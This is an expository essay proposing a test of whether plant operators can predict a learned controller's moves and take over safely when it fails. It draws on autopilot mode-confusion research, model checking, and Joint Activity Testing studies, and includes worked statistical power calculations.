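Airline pilots who use an autopilot every day can still misunderstand it. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to explain gaps that earlier researchers had found in Boeing 737 pilots' knowledge of the autopilot. The autopilot has modes for tasks such as climbing or holding an altitude, and rules determine when it switches between them. Javaux wrote out 44 of these rules, using manuals, interviews and simulator sessions.

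Javaux distinguished between how often pilots use a rule and how often each of its conditions is met when they use it. Pilots remember a rarely used rule poorly, if at all. When a condition is nearly always met, they tend to remember the rule without it. For example, pressing the altitude-hold switch makes the aircraft level off, unless the autopilot is following the radio beam that guides it down to the runway. Pilots use the switch several times on a normal flight but rarely while following the beam. Some remember only that the switch makes the aircraft level off, so they press it repeatedly during a final approach, when it has no effect.

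Such gaps can also matter when an operator takes over control. Pilots usually practise abandoning a take-off at high speed, when pulling back the thrust levers also switches off the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle stays on and pushes the levers forward again if the pilot lets go.

Pilots also fill gaps in their knowledge by analogy. In several climbing modes, the autopilot levels off by itself near the target altitude. Some pilots expect it to do the same after an abandoned landing, but there it does so only if two further conditions are both met. Otherwise, the aircraft keeps climbing.

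In the stirred tank, the concentration of unreacted feed is nearly always close to its usual value, so an operator can ignore it and still forecast well. In the 96-decision shift described earlier, the rule "open when hot, close when cold, otherwise hold" failed only three times. Over 20 such shifts, an operator would see the rule succeed 1,860 times and fail 60 times, so longer exposure could make them more confident in a wrong rule.

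Javaux called these results preliminary. The estimates of how often pilots met each condition came from interviews with instructors, who also confirmed some difficulties that the method had predicted before anyone reported them. The autopilot followed written rules, so pilots could look up at least some of the exceptions, but operators of a learned controller have no list of exceptions to consult.

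### Finding the states where habit fails

Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes an automatic way to find exceptions. An analyst writes down the machine and the operator's mental model, each as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for any sequence of events in which the two diverge.

The same comparison gives a strict standard, under which a mental model is good enough to forecast the machine if it gives the right next state in every situation that can arise. In practice, an operator may only need to predict the direction of a valve move, not its exact size. Buchner and Funke, in *Finite-state Automata*, recommend laboratory tasks with a fixed set of states, partly because these tasks let researchers test systematically what people have learned.

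The test for the tank in the rest of this section is a proposed design. Suppose the controller behaves as if it calculated:

x = (T − 80) + 5(C − 1)

T is the temperature in degrees and C is the concentration as a multiple of its usual value. The controller opens the valve one step if x is 1 or more, closes it one step if x is −1 or less, and otherwise holds. At 76 degrees with twice the usual concentration, x is −4 + 5, or 1, so the valve opens. At the same temperature with the usual concentration, x is −4, so the valve closes. The operator's habit is the same rule without the concentration term.

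A real learned controller has no such simple formula, but engineers can feed readings into a copy of it and record what it does. They could try every whole degree from 74 to 86 with ten concentrations from 0.2 to 2 times the usual one. The habit and the controller's rule give different answers in 34 of these 130 combinations. A process engineer would then remove any combinations that the tank cannot reach. The search could still miss disagreements at values between those tested, and a controller that also uses earlier readings would have to be tested on whole sequences instead of single states.

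Researchers should work out an operator's habit from the records the operator has watched rather than guess it. They can look for the simplest rule that predicts nearly all of the controller's moves in those records. They should also ask operators what they would do by hand, because people often predict the move they would make themselves.

### Four kinds of question

The test combines routine and off-normal states with agreement and disagreement between the habit and the controller's rule.

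| | Habit and rule agree | Habit and rule disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 81 degrees, usual concentration: both say "open" | 80 degrees, concentration 20% high after a regular change of feed: habit says "hold", the controller opens |
| Off-normal | 84 degrees, usual concentration, fouled cooling jacket: both say "open" | 76 degrees, twice the usual concentration after cold feed: habit says "close", the controller opens |

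Suppose there are ten questions of each kind, and every operator slips on one question in ten, picking one of the other two actions at random. The table shows the average number of correct answers for four kinds of operator.

| Operator | Routine, agree | Routine, disagree | Off-normal, agree | Off-normal, disagree | Total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on habit | 9 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 19 |
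| Has also memorized the routine exceptions | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Expects the reverse of habit in off-normal states | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 19 |
| Understands the rule | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 |

An operator who has memorized the routine exceptions would seem knowledgeable on a test limited to routine states. An operator who expects the opposite of the usual move would do well if the usual move were wrong in every off-normal question. Only an operator who understands the rule does well on all four kinds of question, so researchers should report the four scores separately.

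Wrong answers can also show whether an operator is guessing or relying on habit. Each question on which habit and the rule lead to different answers has a correct answer, a habitual answer and a third option. An operator who guesses will choose the habitual answer about a third of the time, while one who relies on habit will choose it about 90% of the time. Both need to learn the rule, but the operator who relies on habit also has to unlearn a false one.

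Ten questions of each kind are enough to separate these extreme cases, but most operators will fall between them. If someone gets 6 out of 10 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 31% to 83%. A plant would need more questions before making an important decision about one person.

A simulator study found some evidence that people can do well while conditions are steady but badly once they change. Ulrich (2017), in *The Development and Evaluation of Attention and Situation Awareness Measures*, compared eight operators from a university steam plant with students on Rancor, a simplified nuclear plant simulator. While the simulation was paused, participants said whether quantities had been rising, falling or staying the same. Students reported the turbine's trends very accurately only when it was off and its readings barely changed, whereas operators remained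 accurate when it was running. The study included very few operators, and its questions were about the process rather than a controller's next move.

### When will the controller fail, and what then?

An operator might forecast every valve move correctly without knowing which moves are mistakes. Suppose the concentration sensor sticks at its usual reading while unreacted feed builds up to twice that level. At 76 degrees, the controller closes the valve when it should open it. The test would show the operator these readings along with a record of the cold feed, and ask three questions:

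- What will the valve do next?
- If the controller stays in charge, will the tank stay below the 90-degree trip for the next hour?
- What would you do now?

An operator who reads only the sensor can answer the first question correctly and then say that the tank is safe. To get the second right, they have to work out from the cold feed that the sensor is probably wrong. Researchers can check the second answer by letting the simulation run, and the third by simulating each possible response to see which ones keep the tank safe.

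Each case in which the controller fails needs a matching case in which it succeeds. If the sensor works, the controller opens the valve at 76 degrees and the operator should leave it alone. Without such cases, an operator who always chose to take over would get a perfect score, much as drivers whose car ignored every obstacle could have stayed safe by never trusting it. With equal numbers of both cases, that operator would be right half the time.

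Researchers have already varied AI performance in this way with Joint Activity Testing, which a laboratory at Ohio State University has developed since 2020. The method measures how people perform with an AI when the AI does well, moderately and badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of an emergency, with notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

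When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. Participants handled some of these cases easily without AI, but with the misleading predictions they treated emergencies as non-emergencies and vice versa. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Averaging over all the cases would have hidden how badly participants did when the AI was wrong.

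Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably shows who will recover from an AI's mistakes. This is a reason not to treat hours of exposure as evidence that an operator is ready. But in the nursing study, the AI only gave advice and did not control anything, nearly all the participants were students, and nobody took a prediction test.

To apply the method to the tank, researchers could have operators supervise three versions of the controller. One would handle the cold feed well, another would let the tank reach 84 degrees before recovering, and the third would close the valve when it should open it. Other operators would run the tank by hand, to show whether each version led to better or worse results than no controller. Such a test takes expertise, time and money. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical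 settings* (2025), most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants.

### From forecasts to a takeover

Even a perfect score on these questions would not show that an operator can take over safely. Researchers would have to compare the scores with how well operators take over on a simulator. In a first session, they would record how many hours each operator had worked with the controller, measure how well the operator ran the tank by hand, and give the prediction test without showing the answers.

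About a week later, the operator would supervise a long, quiet run that ended with a silent fault. This fault should differ from those in the test, so that nobody could rely on remembering the answer. If the test included a stuck concentration sensor, the takeover fault could be a temperature sensor that reads three degrees too low. The controller would close the valve in response to the low reading. Researchers would measure how long the tank stayed out of range and how close it came to the trip.

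The score is useful for choosing operators only if it adds something to what the plant already knows about them. Suppose the prediction score has a correlation of 0.30 with takeover performance and manual skill has a correlation of 0.40. Manual skill alone explains 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in takeover performance. The share that both explain together depends on r, the correlation between them:

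R² = (0.30² + 0.40² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.40 × r) / (1 − r²)

If the prediction score and manual skill are uncorrelated (r = 0), the share rises from 16% to 25%. If r is 0.5, it rises only to about 17%, because the prediction test mostly repeats information from the manual test. Researchers would include hours of exposure in the same way.

If understanding the controller helps people take over, scores on the off-normal questions where habit gives the wrong answer should predict takeover performance better than scores on the questions where habit gives the right one. If both predict it equally well, the test may be measuring something more general, such as how carefully people work.

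Much of this design is borrowed, but the central parts are new.

| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Asking questions while a simulation is paused | Established practice |
| Comparing a user's mental model with a machine to find surprises | Existing method for automation with a fixed set of states |
| Testing people with strong, mediocre and poor AI performance | Existing method (Joint Activity Testing) |
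| Checking whether a test score predicts later performance | Established practice |
| Choosing a learned controller's states by whether habit and rule disagree | Proposed here |
| Comparing those forecasts with a later takeover from the same controller | Proposed here |

### Only one first surprise

A takeover test is most realistic the first time it surprises an operator, so researchers get only one such measurement per person. That measurement is noisy because the operator may happen to be looking at the right screen when the fault begins.

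The prediction test may also change what operators pay attention to when they supervise the controller a week later. Ulrich provides a little evidence from an eye-tracking study of 12 students who used Rancor with and without freeze probes. With the probes, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the alarms, but the difference met only a lenient standard of significance (p = 0.08). It disappeared when the students also had to click on readings they had checked. The probes had no clear effect on attention to the reactor or steam generators. The experiment was too small to rule out moderate effects, and its questions did not ask students to predict what a controller would do.

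Researchers could measure whether taking the prediction test affects how operators handle a takeover by randomly assigning some operators to take it only afterward. If those who took it beforehand handled the fault better, the questions probably helped. That would make the test useful as training, but tested operators' takeovers would then not be typical of the rest of the crew.

### Why it takes about 114 people

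To calculate how many people a trial needs to detect a correlation of 0.26, the average for situation awareness, researchers first convert it to a scale on which chance errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For r = 0.26, z is 0.266. With n people, its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is 1/√(n − 3). A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of such a result (80% power), the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total:

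0.266 = 2.80 / √(n − 3)

This gives n = (2.80/0.266)² + 3, or about 114 people. With 16 people, as in the Idaho experiment, researchers would detect a correlation of this size only about one time in six. Thirty-five people would be enough if the true correlation were 0.46.

Showing that the score adds information beyond manual skill can require many more people. In the example where the score and manual skill have a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 490 people, compared with about 70 if the two were unrelated.

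Testing each person on several faults would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose a single takeover has a reliability of 0.5, so half the variation between people comes from lasting differences in skill. If the correlation with one takeover is 0.26, the correlation with an average of four would be about 0.33, and about 70 people would be enough to detect it. But each operator would already expect trouble in the last three takeovers. Several plants that use similar controllers could instead pool their results, if they all gave the same test and measured takeovers the same way.

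### Students in place of operators

Few plants could supply 114 operators, so researchers often use students instead. *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget* presents using students on simplified simulators as a cheap way to collect more data on control room work. But a test that works with students may not work with operators.

In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 nuclear plant operators with 20 nuclear engineering students on Rancor. Each person worked through three ordinary scenarios, such as starting up the plant, and three with faults. Operators made about a third fewer errors per task than students. They took longer per task in ordinary scenarios (6.2 seconds against 5.6) but less time in scenarios with faults (about 3.4 against 4.7), a reversal that a study of routine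 work alone would have missed.

Students who rated their awareness higher tended to make fewer errors (r = −0.36), but among operators there was almost no relationship (r = 0.03). The correlation for both groups combined was −0.25, which would have wrongly suggested a link among the operators. The awareness measures were self-ratings, not prediction scores, and the operators made so few errors that there was little variation to explain. Even so, researchers cannot assume that a correlation found among students also holds for operators.

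Operators also bring habits from their own plants. In Ulrich's experiment, the steam plant operators earned less simulated revenue on their first run than students did, but then caught up. Ulrich suggests that the operators at first expected Rancor to behave like the plant they knew. The groups' patterns of improvement did not differ significantly (p = 0.08). But if existing habits do the most harm at first, they would affect the first surprise in a takeover trial more than later ones, and students without those habits would not show the problem.

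Students could still help to develop the test. Researchers could let one group of students watch only routine records of the tank and teach another group how concentration affects the controller. If the two groups scored about the same, the test would be unlikely to show what an operator understands. Researchers would then test experienced operators to see whether the scores predict takeovers.

### What a cheap test is good for

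A prediction test could be useful before anyone completes a takeover trial. Once engineers have chosen the states, a 40-question test requires only saved readings and a computer, whereas a takeover session requires a simulator, an instructor and several hours of an operator's time. The test can also reveal mistakes that many operators share. If 30 out of 40 operators wrongly expect the valve to close at 76 degrees with twice the usual concentration, the plant should improve its training or displays, whether or not individual scores predict takeover performance.

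The test could also help a plant decide who gets simulator time first. Suppose 10 of 40 operators would handle a takeover badly, and the test flags 6 of them along with 9 of the 30 who would cope. This is a weak test, with a correlation of about 0.27 between being flagged and handling a takeover badly. But if the plant has time to train only 15 people, training the flagged group would reach 6 of the 10 who most need help, while choosing 15 at random would reach about 4 on average.

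Of the remaining 25 operators, 4 (16%) would still handle a takeover badly. If passing the test let operators skip simulator practice, those four would miss training they need. An operator flagged by mistake would lose only a few hours to extra practice. The plant can therefore use a low score to bring training forward, but it needs stronger evidence before using a high score to cancel it. It should also change the questions regularly, because operators who share the answers could pass without understanding the controller any better.
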